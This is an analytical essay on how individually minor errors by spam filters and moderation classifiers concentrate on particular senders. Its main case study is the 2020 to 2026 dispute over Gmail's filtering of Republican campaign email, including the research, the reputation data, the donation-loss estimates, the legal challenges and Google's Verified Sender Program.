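# When individually minor automated errors add up to systematic harm

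## Error rates, averages and who bears the errors

Spam filters, content-moderation classifiers, network blocklists and detectors of AI-written text sort huge numbers of items into acceptable and unacceptable, mostly without human review. In most of these decisions, a single error does little harm and someone can usually reverse it. For example, a recipient can retrieve an email from the spam folder, and a platform can restore a post on appeal. The companies that run these systems accept some rate of error in exchange for automation. That is reasonable for any one error, but less obviously so for all of them together, because an error rate is an average. A 1% rate could mean that everyone loses one message in a hundred, or that a few people lose most of what they send.

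### From a score to an action

A classifier is a program that assigns items to categories. It usually computes a score and uses a threshold to turn that score into an action. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes a filter simple enough to follow by hand. The filter counts how often each word occurs in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones. From these counts it gives each word a probability, between 0.01 and 0.99, that a message containing it is spam. When a new message arrives, the filter takes the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from a neutral 0.5. It multiplies those probabilities together, multiplies their complements (one minus each) together, and divides the first product by the sum of the two. If the result is above 0.9, it treats the message as spam. In Graham's own mail, "madam" had a probability of 0.99 and "describe" had 0.01, so a message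 with both words and no other notable ones would score 0.5. Filters are now far more complex, but they usually still compare a score with a threshold.

A false positive is a legitimate item that the system wrongly flags, blocks or removes. A false negative is an unwanted item that it lets through. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Garcia, Hoepman and van Nieuwenhuizen (2004), in *Spam Filter Analysis*, point out that a filter can eliminate false negatives by blocking all mail, or false positives by blocking none, without distinguishing spam from legitimate mail.

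The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate items that the system wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserved the flag. Precision also depends on the base rate, meaning how common the unwanted thing is among all items, so it can change while the false-positive rate stays the same. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail and catches 95% of spam. If it sees a million messages of each kind, it flags 950,000 spam messages and 10,000 legitimate ones, for a precision of 99%. If the same filter sees a million legitimate messages and only 10,000 spam messages, it flags 9,500 spam messages and 10,000 legitimate ones, and precision drops to 49%. Base rates vary widely in practice. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" Spam Filtering*, reported spam shares from 16.6% to 88.2% across research datasets, and from 32% to 90% in one person's mail within a single month.

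### The same average for two groups

Suppose a filter handles 1,000,000 legitimate messages and wrongly flags 1% of them, or 10,000. One group of senders writes 50,000 of the messages (5%) and has a false-positive rate of 8.6%, while the rate for everyone else is 0.6%. The small group then bears 4,300 of the errors, and everyone else bears the remaining 5,700. The overall rate of 1% is accurate but doesn't show this disparity.

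If the errors are independent, someone in the small group who sends 20 messages has a 0.914^20, or about 17%, chance of getting them all through, and therefore about an 83% chance of losing at least one. For someone outside the group who sends 20 messages, the chance of losing at least one is about 11%.

Errors may not be independent, though, because a filter that reacts to something stable about a sender, such as an address or a way of writing, will repeatedly flag the same people's messages. In an extreme case, the small group consists of 2,500 people with 20 messages each, and the filter flags every message from 215 of them and none from the rest. The total is still 4,300 errors and the group's rate is still 8.6%, but 91% of the group never notice a problem, while 215 people cannot get a message through. These versions differ in concentration, the degree to which errors fall on a small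 share of people, groups or organisations.

Published average error rates don't show who bears the errors. In *The mail you want, not the spam you don’t*, Gmail product manager Somanchi (2015) put the amount of wanted mail landing in the spam folder at under 0.05%. If that is a share of wanted mail, it means fewer than 500 messages in a million. If all of them came from senders responsible for 1% of wanted mail, those senders could be losing almost 5% of their messages, and Google's figure would still be correct.

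Some clustering of errors is to be expected, because a score depends on an item's features and people share features with others like them. Graham's filter gave the word "republic" a score of 0.99 because it appeared often in Nigerian scam emails, which would count against an honest correspondent writing from a country with that word in its name. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) raises the same problem with proposals to scan private messages on people's own devices. Europol, the European Union's police agency, used a list of some 5,000 words for drugs and guns. The paper argues that a system that reported everyone whose messages contained more than a certain number of these words would report many law-abiding hunters, gun collectors and writers.

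Comparing groups by their total error rates can also hide who is harmed. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that two groups can have similar totals while one gets more of the false positives and the other more of the false negatives. Its example is American drug enforcement. Studies suggest that drug use is about equally common across ethnic groups, but enforcement falls heavily on African Americans, so a disproportionate share of the false negatives, which benefit the drug users who are missed, goes to everyone else.

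### How small errors become large

Sometimes many people each lose a little. Graham estimated the time lost to spam by assuming that each recipient takes one second to delete it. For a million recipients, that is 278 hours, or about seven forty-hour weeks (Graham put it at five). Garcia and colleagues cite a European estimate that spam costs the average user about 30 euros a year, and about 10 billion euros a year in total once providers' storage and bandwidth are included. These figures are for spam itself, but the minutes people spend rescuing legitimate mail add up in the same way. For this kind of harm, the overall error rate is a good measure, and lowering the rate lowers the harm.

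The average error rate is a poor measure when the same person bears the loss repeatedly. Losing one message in twenty is a nuisance that a follow-up fixes. The 215 senders above lose the follow-up too, and a charity or small business in that position has in effect lost the use of email through a series of decisions that each looked trivial. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) uses the term "patterned inequality" for the related case in which successive decision-makers keep denying the same people's claims.

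Systemic failure occurs when every available system refuses the same person. Low-stakes errors do little harm partly because the person can turn to another provider, platform or employer. If three unrelated filters each wrongly refuse 8.6% of a group's messages, all three will refuse the same message about 6 times in 10,000. If all three run the same model, the figure is 860 in 10,000. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* gives the example of hiring, where over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor, HireVue. Researchers have to measure how far the errors of separate systems coincide in practice.

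### Disparity and error

Every message in the million-message example was legitimate, so any flag was an error. With real systems, outsiders do not have that information. They usually see a disparity, which is a difference between groups in how often a system flags them, whether or not the flags are errors.

After the 2020 American election, Twitter suspended accounts that had shared the hashtag #Trump2020 more often than accounts that had shared #VoteBidenHarris2020. In a sample of 9,000 accounts, it had suspended 19.6% of the first group and 4.5% of the second by July 2021 (Mosleh 2024, *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*). The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites, whether the sites were rated by professional fact-checkers or by politically balanced groups of laypeople. A neutral rule against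 misinformation could therefore have produced a gap of this kind, though the researchers leave open whether Twitter's rule was neutral. Comparing the average conduct of two groups also cannot show which individual suspensions were mistakes.

Similar disparities in removal rates can also have different causes. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed 909 social media users about removals they disagreed with for *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*. Conservatives reported losing posts more often than moderates (34% against 25%), and transgender people more often than cisgender people (46% against 26%). Black respondents reported losing whole accounts more often than white respondents (16% against 10%). The researchers then analysed what 207 people from the three groups wrote about their removals, and checked the descriptions against the platforms' rules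 where they could. Among conservatives, 14 of 70 described posts that were clearly misinformation. Among transgender participants, 14 of 66 described posts that a platform had removed as "adult" although they followed the rules. Black participants more often described losing posts about racism or racial justice. The counts are small, and the researchers relied on participants' descriptions without seeing the posts or the platforms' logs. Still, the pattern among conservatives looks mostly like enforcement and the pattern among transgender participants looks like error, a difference that the removal rates alone would not show.

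Separating them requires a judgment of each item that does not depend on the system under examination, which is difficult to get. Complaint counts are not a reliable substitute, because users' reports can be biased. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) tested reporting in five studies, on party, vaccination, climate change and abortion, and found that users' reports commonly favored their own group. Recruited raters also differ. In *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), participants saw identical comments, but the predicted probability of asking for a comment's removal was 0.39 for Asian participants, 0.35 for Black participants and 0.33 for Hispanic participants. Differences in how toxic they found the comments did not explain the gaps.

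One way around this is to count only the judgments that opponents share. On X (formerly Twitter), users can attach a "Community Note" to a misleading post, and the platform rates a note helpful only if people who usually disagree both endorse it. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that Republicans had written the posts behind 60% of all proposed notes and 70% of the helpful ones, 2.3 times the Democrats' share of helpful notes. Because these judgments are made post by post and require agreement between opponents, the difference is hard to attribute to partisan raters. However, the data cover only posts that somebody wrote a note about.

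Unequal false-positive rates do not prove a double standard, even when the correct verdict on every item is known. For example, a spam filter might score 2,000 messages from each of two groups of senders and flag every message that scores above 0.5. Its scores are equally reliable for both groups: nine in ten messages scored 0.9 are spam, as are one in ten of those scored 0.1. In one group, half the messages score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, so the filter wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 legitimate messages, or 10%. In the other, only 200 messages score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, so it wrongly flags 20 of 1,640, or 1.2%. The rates differ only because spam makes up 50% of the first group's messages and 18% of the second's.

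*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) develops this argument with data on criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. Risk scores there worked about equally well for Black and white defendants at separating those later arrested for a violent offence from those who were not. Yet the false-positive rate was much higher for Black defendants, whose recorded rearrest rate was 21%, against 12% for white defendants. Equalising the error rates would mean holding the two groups to different thresholds. The argument relies on rearrest as a record of who reoffended, which the paper calls an approximation, so it again depends on a trustworthy verdict on each case.

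None of this helps the honest sender in the first group, who loses one message in ten largely because of what others in the group send. Using a single threshold may be a defence against a charge of discrimination, but it leaves the errors as concentrated as before.

### How early spam research chose a tolerable rate

In the early years of spam filtering, people often decided arbitrarily how many false positives were too many. The 2003 Data Mining Cup, a competition for classifiers, capped the false-positive rate at 1%, and Fawcett notes that the organisers gave no justification for the figure. The filter in the million-message example would have met this limit, despite its 8.6% figure. Graham counted every word in legitimate mail twice to reduce false positives, a weighting he arrived at by trial and error.

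A more explicit approach starts with a ratio, λ, for how many times worse it is to block a legitimate message than to let a spam through. The best policy is then to flag a message only when its probability of being spam exceeds λ/(1+λ). In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues tried ratios of 999, 9 and 1, which give thresholds of 0.999, 0.9 and 0.5. Their test collection held 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. Their results imply that the simplest version of the filter wrongly blocked about two messages at each of the two higher ratios. With those errors, the filter was 3.7 times better than no filter at a ratio of 9, but more than four times worse at 999.

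The ratio of 999, which came from an earlier paper, suits a filter that deletes what it blocks, since most users would find the loss of a real message unacceptable. The ratio of 9 is for a filter that returns the message and asks the sender to try again at a private address, perhaps after answering a riddle. It accounts for the sender's extra work. A ratio of 1 may be acceptable, Androutsopoulos and colleagues wrote, "if the recipient does not care about extra work imposed on the sender". This lets the recipient decide whether the sender's work counts. A later paper, *Stacking classifiers for anti-spam filtering of e-mail*, took all three ratios from previous research but justified the ratio of 1 differently, as suitable for a filter that only marks messages as possible spam.

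Garcia and colleagues ranked filters by a single "wrongness" score: the false-positive rate plus 0.01, squared, times the false-negative rate plus 0.01. By this formula, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate mail and misses 10% of spam gets the same score as one that blocks no legitimate mail and misses 43% of spam. They argue for treating false positives as worse, but how much worse depends on the exponent they picked. To avoid such guesswork, Fawcett would let the end user set how much each kind of error counts, because only that person knows what a mistake would mean. But the end user here is the recipient, so the sender, who may never learn why no reply came, has no say in the setting.

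Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, counted five false positives in about 7,740 legitimate emails, a rate of 0.06%, and warned against trusting a number from so small a sample. The five emails are more informative than the rate. They were two newsletters from companies that had just switched to commercial mailing services, a back-order notice, a party reminder, and a message from someone in Egypt, typed in capitals, which the filter scored like a Nigerian scam. Graham treated these as bugs to fix one by one. He added that the legitimate emails a word filter blocks at least read like spam, whereas those blocked by a blacklist of mail servers are "just mail from people who chose the wrong ISP" (internet provider). Fawcett records a cruder version from 2002, when spammers had found many unprotected servers in Asia, mainly in Korea and China, and some providers briefly blocked all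 email from certain Asian countries.

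## Campaign email and spam filters, 2020 to 2026

American election campaigns raise much of their money by email, so a spam filter that treats one party's mail more strictly can lose that party donors. Republicans have accused Gmail of this since 2020, and Google denies it. The dispute has led to a public dataset of more than 300,000 emails, and since September 2026 political committees have had a way to bypass Gmail's usual filtering.

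### A test with 102 email accounts

For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022), four computer scientists at North Carolina State University opened 102 email accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They signed every account up for mail from 236 candidates in the 2020 elections: Joe Biden, Donald Trump, 78 people running for the Senate and 156 for the House. Between 1 July and 30 November 2020, the accounts received 318,108 emails.

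The researchers never opened or moved a message in 22 accounts on each service. In those accounts, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican mail and 8.2% of Democratic mail to spam. The other two services sent a larger share of Democratic mail to spam. Outlook's rates were 95.8% for Democratic mail and 75.4% for Republican mail, and Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic mail.

Later accounts often distort these figures. Fortune (2022) gave Gmail's rates as roughly 10% and 77%, which are upper limits from the paper's introduction, not the averages. Phillips and Brandl, in *US Email Politics*, wrote that a Republican email was 59.3% more likely to go to spam than a Democratic one. The gap was about 59 percentage points, which made a Republican email roughly eight times as likely to go to spam. Outlook filtered a larger share of Republican mail than Gmail did, but Gmail stood out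 for the gap between the parties.

The rates varied little between accounts, and the account holder's apparent age, sex and ethnicity made no difference. This suggests that the filters were reacting to something stable about the senders or their messages. If so, when most of a campaign's emails to one new Gmail user went to spam, most of its emails to other new Gmail users probably did too.

Party was not the only factor, however. The Markup (2020), a news site that investigates technology, had already signed a single Gmail address up to candidates, advocacy groups and think tanks for four months. About 40% of the 5,134 emails went to spam, from senders across the political spectrum. Among candidates for the Democratic nomination, Gmail put 63% of Pete Buttigieg's emails in the primary inbox but sent more than 90% of those from Bernie Sanders and Amy Klobuchar to the "promotions" tab. The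 primary inbox also received 99% of the mail from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and 75% of the mail from the Democratic Socialists of America. A single address is a small basis for conclusions, but party cannot explain differences this large between candidates of the same party.

Whether 67.6% is an error rate depends on the definition of spam. Under the older definitions that Iqbal and colleagues list, spam is mail the recipient did not ask for. Their accounts had signed up for all the emails, so every flagged message was a false positive, on all three services and for both parties. Google defines spam as content the user does not want. An account that subscribes to 236 candidates from both parties and never opens a message gives no sign of what its owner wants, and few real voters behave like that. By Google's definition, the test measured a disparity between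 the parties but not the number of errors.

### Comparing similar emails

The two parties' emails might simply have been different. Ideally, candidates from both parties would have sent identical messages to the test accounts, but the researchers could not arrange that. They instead used propensity score matching, which selects comparable groups from non-randomised data.

For Gmail, the researchers used a statistical model (a logistic regression) to estimate, from each email's measurable features, the probability that a Republican had sent it, called the email's propensity score. They paired each Republican email with the Democratic email whose score was closest, and dropped Republican emails that had no Democratic score within a set distance, which started at 0.2 standard deviations of all the scores. If the average scores of the two matched groups still differed by more than a tenth of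 a standard deviation, they shortened the distance and matched again. This produced two groups of equal size with similar features, and the researchers compared the share of each that had gone to spam.

They ran this procedure seven times for each service. One run used ten features of an email's form, such as word count, readability and the number of links, images and capitalised words. The other six used vocabulary from different kinds of campaign email, including fundraising, political issues and getting people to vote. On Gmail the gap between the parties stayed above 40 points in every run and close to the original 59 in most. It shrank most in the runs on campaign events and political issues. Gmail had sent almost all Republican emails on a few topics to spam, among them Senator Lindsey Graham and the "radical left". Democrats rarely wrote about these topics, so most of those emails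 had no Democratic match and were excluded.

This is good evidence against the simplest innocent explanation, that Republican emails were longer, louder or more crowded with links. Its weakness is that each run matched emails on only one set of features, so two emails matched on length and links might have been an appeal for money and an invitation to a rally.

More seriously, matching can only remove differences in the features that go into the model. Mail providers also use sender reputation, a score they give a domain or internet address based on its past behaviour and complaints about it. Replying to an official complaint about Gmail, Google (2022) listed the signals its filter uses, including the sender's domain and internet address, whether bulk senders authenticate their mail, and whether users mark messages as spam or show that they want them.

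Iqbal and colleagues knew only the address of the server that each email came from, and they left it out of the matching. Four large marketing firms had sent over 80% of each party's mail, and two of them, Amazon SES and Mailgun, were used by both parties. The researchers thought it very unlikely that a filter would penalise mail just for coming from such large firms. But Gmail's filtering depends on domains as well as servers, and a campaign can ruin its own domain's reputation while using a respectable firm. For example, two campaigns from different parties might send the same text through the same firm. If 5 in 1,000 recipients report one campaign's mail as spam and 1 in 1,000 report the other's, a filter that learns from reports will treat them differently. In all seven matching runs, that difference would have appeared to be an effect of party.

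The researchers concluded that a sender's politics "appears to play some role" and suggested that the filters might have learned from voters who marked campaign emails as spam. The published version of the paper was more cautious, according to *MUR 7991* (2023), the Federal Election Commission's analysis of that complaint. In it, the researchers acknowledged that they could not tell how much the spam rates depended on how many emails a campaign sent, how long it had been active or how many other people had reported its mail.

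If the filters did learn from reports, the outcome could still be unfair. People tend to report abuse online in ways that favour their own side, and they may do the same with spam. A party that is unpopular among a provider's users would then get a worse reputation than its opponents for the same conduct. This might explain why the three services leaned in different directions, if their users differ politically, but Iqbal and colleagues had no data on other users.

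Gmail tended to mark a larger share of a party's email as spam in weeks when that party sent more. The correlation was 0.44 for Republicans and 0.45 for Democrats, which accounts for about a fifth of the week-to-week variation in each party's spam rate. Higher volume therefore seems to have raised both parties' spam rates, but the Democratic rate stayed below 15% throughout while the Republican rate climbed as the election approached.

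### What recipients could change

Iqbal and colleagues also tested how far recipients can correct the filter, using three more sets of four accounts on each service. In one set they opened every message, including those in the spam folder. In another they moved everything from the spam folder to the inbox every five days, and in the third they moved everything from the inbox to spam.

| Gmail accounts | Democratic mail in spam | Republican mail in spam |
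|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| After moving all spam to the inbox five times | 0% | 5.34% |
| After moving all inbox mail to spam five times | 54.2% | 83.9% |

On Gmail, the disparity was mostly a default that users could override. A Republican supporter who moved every campaign email out of spam a few times would have received nearly all of the later ones in the inbox. Opening messages without moving them changed almost nothing. On Outlook, moving emails out of spam lowered the spam rate by only 5 points for Democrats and 8.3 points for Republicans.

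This assumes people look in their spam folders. Iqbal and colleagues think undecided voters rarely do, so the default filtering would stay in place for them. Someone who had signed up out of mild curiosity would have seen most of one party's emails and about a third of the other's.

Later tests used different methods, so their results are hard to compare with those from 2020. Phillips and Brandl found 13.8% of candidates' emails in spam in 2024. In March 2026 Inbox.GOP, a Republican-side project that monitors email delivery, reported on more than 12,000 emails. According to Townhall (2026), a conservative news site, the test accounts regularly opened and clicked on all content equally, and 64% of Democratic and 46% of Republican emails reached the inbox. Because the accounts treated both parties' emails the same way, their behaviour cannot explain the gap. However, a sender's reputation depends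 on everyone who receives its mail, and the test accounts could not control for that.

### The WinRed link

In the summer of 2025 the argument shifted to the donation links inside the emails. Republican campaigns collect donations through an online platform called WinRed, and Democratic campaigns use a rival called ActBlue. Targeted Victory, a consultancy that works for Republican campaigns, sent two fundraising messages through Gmail that were identical except that one linked to WinRed and the other to ActBlue. PJ Media's *Google Accused of Sending GOP Fundraisers Directly to Spam* (2025) quotes the firm's summary: "ActBlue delivered. WinRed got flagged." The WinRed message carried a warning and went to spam, and the firm said other consultancies and personal Gmail accounts had the same problem, as Townhall reported. In an email of 22 July, Google's support team confirmed that Gmail was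 labelling WinRed links as suspicious and showing users a red banner.

Targeted Victory's test is stronger evidence about cause than matching. The wording was the same in both messages, so if the result holds up on repetition, the link must have made the difference. But the cause could have been the linked domain's reputation rather than its politics. To separate the two, Targeted Victory could have tried a link to a Republican site with a good reputation, or to a non-political site with a bad one.

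WinRed did have a bad record with at least one service. SURBL, which operates from the Netherlands, publishes a blocklist of domains that appear in spam, phishing and malware, and Gmail had used its data for years. According to emailexpert's *The Reputation Service That Got Caught in Political Crossfire*, which openly takes SURBL's side, SURBL had listed WinRed but removed it on 20 August 2025, a week after the *New York Post* reported on Targeted Victory's memo. The article presents the removal as a routine response to new data. On 15 September, after a warning from the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Google announced that Gmail no longer used SURBL's data.

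If the listing triggered Gmail's warning, replacing WinRed's link with one to an unlisted domain would have removed the warning regardless of either site's politics. But the SURBL listing can't explain every warning. In March 2026, six months after Google's announcement, Inbox.GOP posted a Gmail warning on an email from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for the Senate. According to the warning, the email's link, which went to WinRed, led to a site that had hosted phishing pages before.

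SURBL's chief executive, Raymond Dijkxhoorn, told Krebs on Security (2025) that WinRed had damaged its reputation by repeatedly sending mail to spam traps. A spam trap is an email address that never signed up for anything and exists only to catch senders of unsolicited mail, so mail to one suggests that the sender collected the address from the web or bought it in a list. The Estonian company Koli-Lõks, which monitors its own traps, published a graph for the last week of July 2025 in which WinRed's emails hit the traps almost four times as often as ActBlue's.

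That comparison counts hits in a week, not hits per message sent. If WinRed had sent 40 million emails that week and hit traps 400 times, while ActBlue had sent 10 million and hit them 100 times, both would have hit a trap once in every 100,000 messages. Dijkxhoorn described WinRed as a much more aggressive sender, so volume could explain some of the gap. Many of Koli-Lõks's traps also sit on old domains that may once have belonged to American organisations. Some hits there could come from senders carelessly using lists that nobody has cleaned for years, rather than from buying addresses.

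Dijkxhoorn thinks the senders who hit SURBL's own traps collected the addresses themselves or, more likely, bought them. When WinRed asked about its listing, Dijkxhoorn suggested likely causes. According to Dijkxhoorn, WinRed replied that SURBL was interfering with American elections. WinRed did not respond to Krebs's request for comment. Some Republicans agree with Dijkxhoorn's diagnosis. After a week on the phone with Republican consultants, a conservative commentator writing in the newsletter ewerickson blamed them for managing their lists poorly, but allowed that hostile Google employees might also be involved.

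Krebs on Security is less reliable about the earlier research, which it calls a "debunked" study by political consultants. Computer scientists conducted the study, and spam-trap counts from 2025 cannot refute what their accounts received in 2020.

Even if WinRed's listing was justified, many of the flagged messages may have been legitimate. Campaigns that collect donations through WinRed put its domain in their emails, so a candidate who writes only to willing subscribers shares a reputation with one who buys addresses, and those subscribers miss emails they asked for. These false positives result from the shared domain's reputation, which no single campaign can repair. Counting them would require asking recipients which of the flagged emails they had signed up for.

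### Estimates of lost donations

Republicans have also tried to estimate how much the filtering cost them in donations. An early estimate, reported by Fox News, was based on the $737 million that conservative candidates raised through WinRed from Gmail users in 2019 and 2020, and on the North Carolina State finding that only about 32% of Republican emails reached Gmail inboxes. If donations rose in proportion to delivery, full delivery would have brought in about $2.3 billion, nearly $1.6 billion more than they raised.

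That reasoning is flawed. The 32% comes from accounts in which no emails were opened, and donors are more likely than most people to look for their candidate's messages. In accounts where emails were repeatedly moved out of spam, about 95% of Republican emails eventually reached the inbox. Donors also receive many appeals from the same campaign, and tripling the number they see is unlikely to triple what they give.

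In July 2026, a study by Ellis and Powell estimated the loss at 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million. Buzzetti used a similar count in the headline *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam*. Donations that were never made appear in no record, so any such figure is the difference between what people gave and an estimate of what they would have given if the emails had arrived.

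The estimate has to separate the effect of the filter from other influences on giving. Political donations respond to filing deadlines, debates and other events, according to the literature cited in *Scalable Amortized Variational Inference for Non-Poisson Buy-'Til-You-Die Models* (2026), a statistical paper that analyses four million donors from the 2020 election. The quality of mailing lists is harder to account for, because a list full of dead or unwilling addresses both brings in fewer donations and triggers the filter. A simple comparison of heavily and lightly filtered campaigns would therefore attribute the effects of a bad list to Gmail. Some donors who miss an email will still give later, through a text message or the candidate's website.

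The average is also puzzling, because $117 million divided by 142,126 is about $823, which is a lot for a first gift in response to a mass email. One possible explanation is that the data omit small gifts. In the data on four million donors, WinRed's gifts appear only if they were above $200. If Ellis and Powell's data had the same cut-off, their average would leave out small gifts, and the true number of missing donations could be higher than they estimated. Alternatively, the $117 million might include later gifts that the new donors would have gone on to make, which would make it a forecast of future giving rather than the amount missing from one round of appeals. The two totals alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

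Some loss is still likely. In mid-2025 Gmail was putting a red warning on one party's main donation link, and it would be surprising if no donor had turned back. The case for a loss in the billions is weak, and the case for $117 million depends on how well the estimate accounted for list quality.

### Why the legal challenges failed

Republicans lost both of their legal actions against Google, and neither decision settled whether Gmail treats the parties equally.

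In April 2022 the Republican National Committee (RNC) and the party's two congressional campaign committees complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign-finance law. Corporations may not contribute to candidates for federal office, and a contribution can be anything of value, including a free service, if the purpose is to influence an election. Using the North Carolina State study as evidence, the committees argued that Google had in effect made an illegal contribution to Biden and other Democrats by filtering Republican mail.

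Google replied that its filter is part of a commercial product and applies to all bulk senders, including Google's own YouTube. It also objected that the researchers had used only 34 accounts on a service with 1.5 billion users. The small sample is a lesser problem, because accounts that were left alone gave such similar results that adding more of them would have changed little. Google's objection to the kind of accounts used was stronger, because new accounts with no history do not show what happens to someone who has used Gmail for years.

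In January 2023 the FEC's commissioners voted 6-0 that there was no reason to believe Google had broken the law, as the agency's *MUR #7991* records. Since no party may hold more than three of the six seats, the vote must have crossed party lines. The decision depended on Google's purpose, because under the FEC's precedents, something a company does for genuine commercial reasons is not a contribution, even if a candidate benefits. Techdirt's *As Expected, FEC Easily Tosses Out GOP’s Whiny Complaint About Google* reproduces a passage in which the commissioners were prepared to assume that the study was sound. They wrote that it "appears to demonstrate a disparate impact", as ABC17 News reported, but did not think a disparity was enough to show a violation.

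The RNC sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail had sent millions of the committee's emails to spam at crucial moments for fundraising, particularly at the end of each month. That timing could fit either deliberate sabotage or a filter that reacts to volume, because political groups send more email at the end of the month, and Gmail's spam rates in 2020 tended to rise in busy weeks.

No court decided between these explanations. The case ended, at least at the appeal stage, on 16 January 2026 with the Ninth Circuit's *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), which upheld a lower court's dismissal. The judges asked only whether the RNC's allegations, if true, would amount to a legal claim. Several of the claims failed largely because the RNC is not a Gmail user:

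- California's rules for common carriers, meaning businesses that carry people, goods or messages for the public, require a special relationship between the carrier and the customer. Filtering is a service that Google provides to its users, and the RNC did not use Gmail to send its emails.
- The state's anti-discrimination law protects people who deal with a business or intend to. The RNC had not signed up for Gmail and did not allege that it wanted to.
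- The negligence claim also needed a special relationship. The judges added that the extent of any economic harm was uncertain, and that a duty of care towards senders might discourage useful spam filtering.

The RNC also sought an injunction under California's unfair competition law, which requires a continuing threat, but by its own account the diversion had stopped in October 2022. The remaining claim, for intentional interference with the RNC's economic relations, required an independently wrongful act, and there was none once the other claims had failed.

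The ruling leaves senders in a weak position. Early filter designers were willing to ignore the sender's trouble if the recipient didn't mind, and the court's reasoning has a similar effect. An organisation that loses thousands of messages has no relationship with the provider on which to base a claim. Each recipient has one, but has lost only a few emails and may not know it. Buzzetti's related complaint, which does not depend on bias, is that four mailbox providers (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL) decide whether a donation link reaches a supporter, and that campaigns have little leverage over them.

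On 28 August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In the letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025), he argued that partisan filtering could be an unfair or deceptive practice because it keeps consumers from receiving messages they expect and from donating as they wish. A practice is deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something important, and unfair if it causes them substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. Ferguson warned that the FTC might investigate, but the letter did not open an investigation.

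The unfairness test does not require intent, so in principle it could cover a filter that nobody designed to be partisan. It would also depend on whether users could reasonably avoid the harm. The 2020 experiment supports both sides on that question, because moving mail out of the spam folder nearly eliminated the problem on Gmail, but only for people who knew to do it.

Ferguson also alleged that Gmail's treatment served "political objectives", but the evidence is thin. The letter relies on the *New York Post* story, complaints from Republican committees, the RNC's lawsuit and a footnote about a leaked video of Google executives upset by Trump's election. The executives' feelings are not evidence of how the filter works. TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with “partisan” spam filters* reported Google's response that its filters apply equally to all senders regardless of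 ideology. Even if the same rules apply to every sender, the results could still be very unequal.

The public record contains no good evidence that the providers created the disparities on purpose, but it also shows no thorough search for such evidence. Iqbal and colleagues wrote that they had no reason to believe the disparities were deliberate, and the reputation data offers an ordinary explanation for at least part of what happened to WinRed. The FEC closed its case without an investigation, and the court dismissed the lawsuit before Google had to hand over evidence.

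### The Verified Sender Program

In August 2026, with midterm elections approaching, Google offered political senders a way around the problem. It announced the change quietly on a help page, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*. Under the Gmail Verified Sender Program, which began on 8 September, qualifying candidates, parties and other political committees in the United States can avoid Gmail's usual spam filtering. They must verify their identity, meet security requirements and keep their spam rate below 0.3% (Horne, 2026, *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political*). Gudeman (2026), in *The BIG Gmail Inbox Shift that Nonprofits Newsletter Writers need to Know*, describes the 0.3% limit as applying to complaints over 14 days. A committee that sends 500,000 emails in that time would have to draw fewer than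 1,500 complaints.

For these senders, the program replaces much of a score they cannot see with a published limit that is the same for both parties. This should help campaigns hurt by bad luck or by a technical signal they do not understand. It does not guarantee equal results. If recipients complain more often about one party's mail, whether because its lists are worse or because more recipients dislike the party, its committees will break the limit more often.

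The program also makes it possible to find out how many of the old flags were mistakes. People seldom complain about messages they never see, so a committee may have had a low complaint rate only because its mail was going to spam. Once its emails reach inboxes, recipients can judge them. If complaint rates for committees that Gmail used to filter heavily now stay well below 0.3%, many of the earlier flags were probably errors. If the rates quickly exceed that threshold, the filter was probably right about much of their mail. Google could publish this comparison by party without revealing anything about individual users.

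If the limit is too generous, recipients get more unwanted email. A complaint rate of 0.3% still allows a lot of it, since most people who are annoyed by an email delete it without reporting it. Both parties fundraise aggressively. The newsletter data4democracy describes how three veterans of the Democrats' congressional campaign committee founded Mothership, a firm that made a business of the party's most aggressive fundraising tactics. End Citizens United, a political committee that Mothership helped launch, spent roughly $20 million on the firm's services between 2015 and 2023. Charities, whose newsletters compete for the same donors' attention, cannot join the program and remain subject to the ordinary filter.

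## Small senders and people who share an internet address

Whether email from charities, clubs and small firms gets delivered depends heavily on the sender's reputation. That reputation is based on the sender's own record and on what others on the same server or network have done. Small senders have little history and usually share a server with strangers, so both can count against them. People who only browse the web can have a similar problem when their internet provider puts hundreds of households behind one address.

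### History and neighbours

Every mail server has a numerical internet address (an IP address), and every message names a domain, such as example.org. According to its *FAQs*, Yahoo considers the reputations of the IP address, the domain, the sender, the links in the message and the network that the IP address belongs to.

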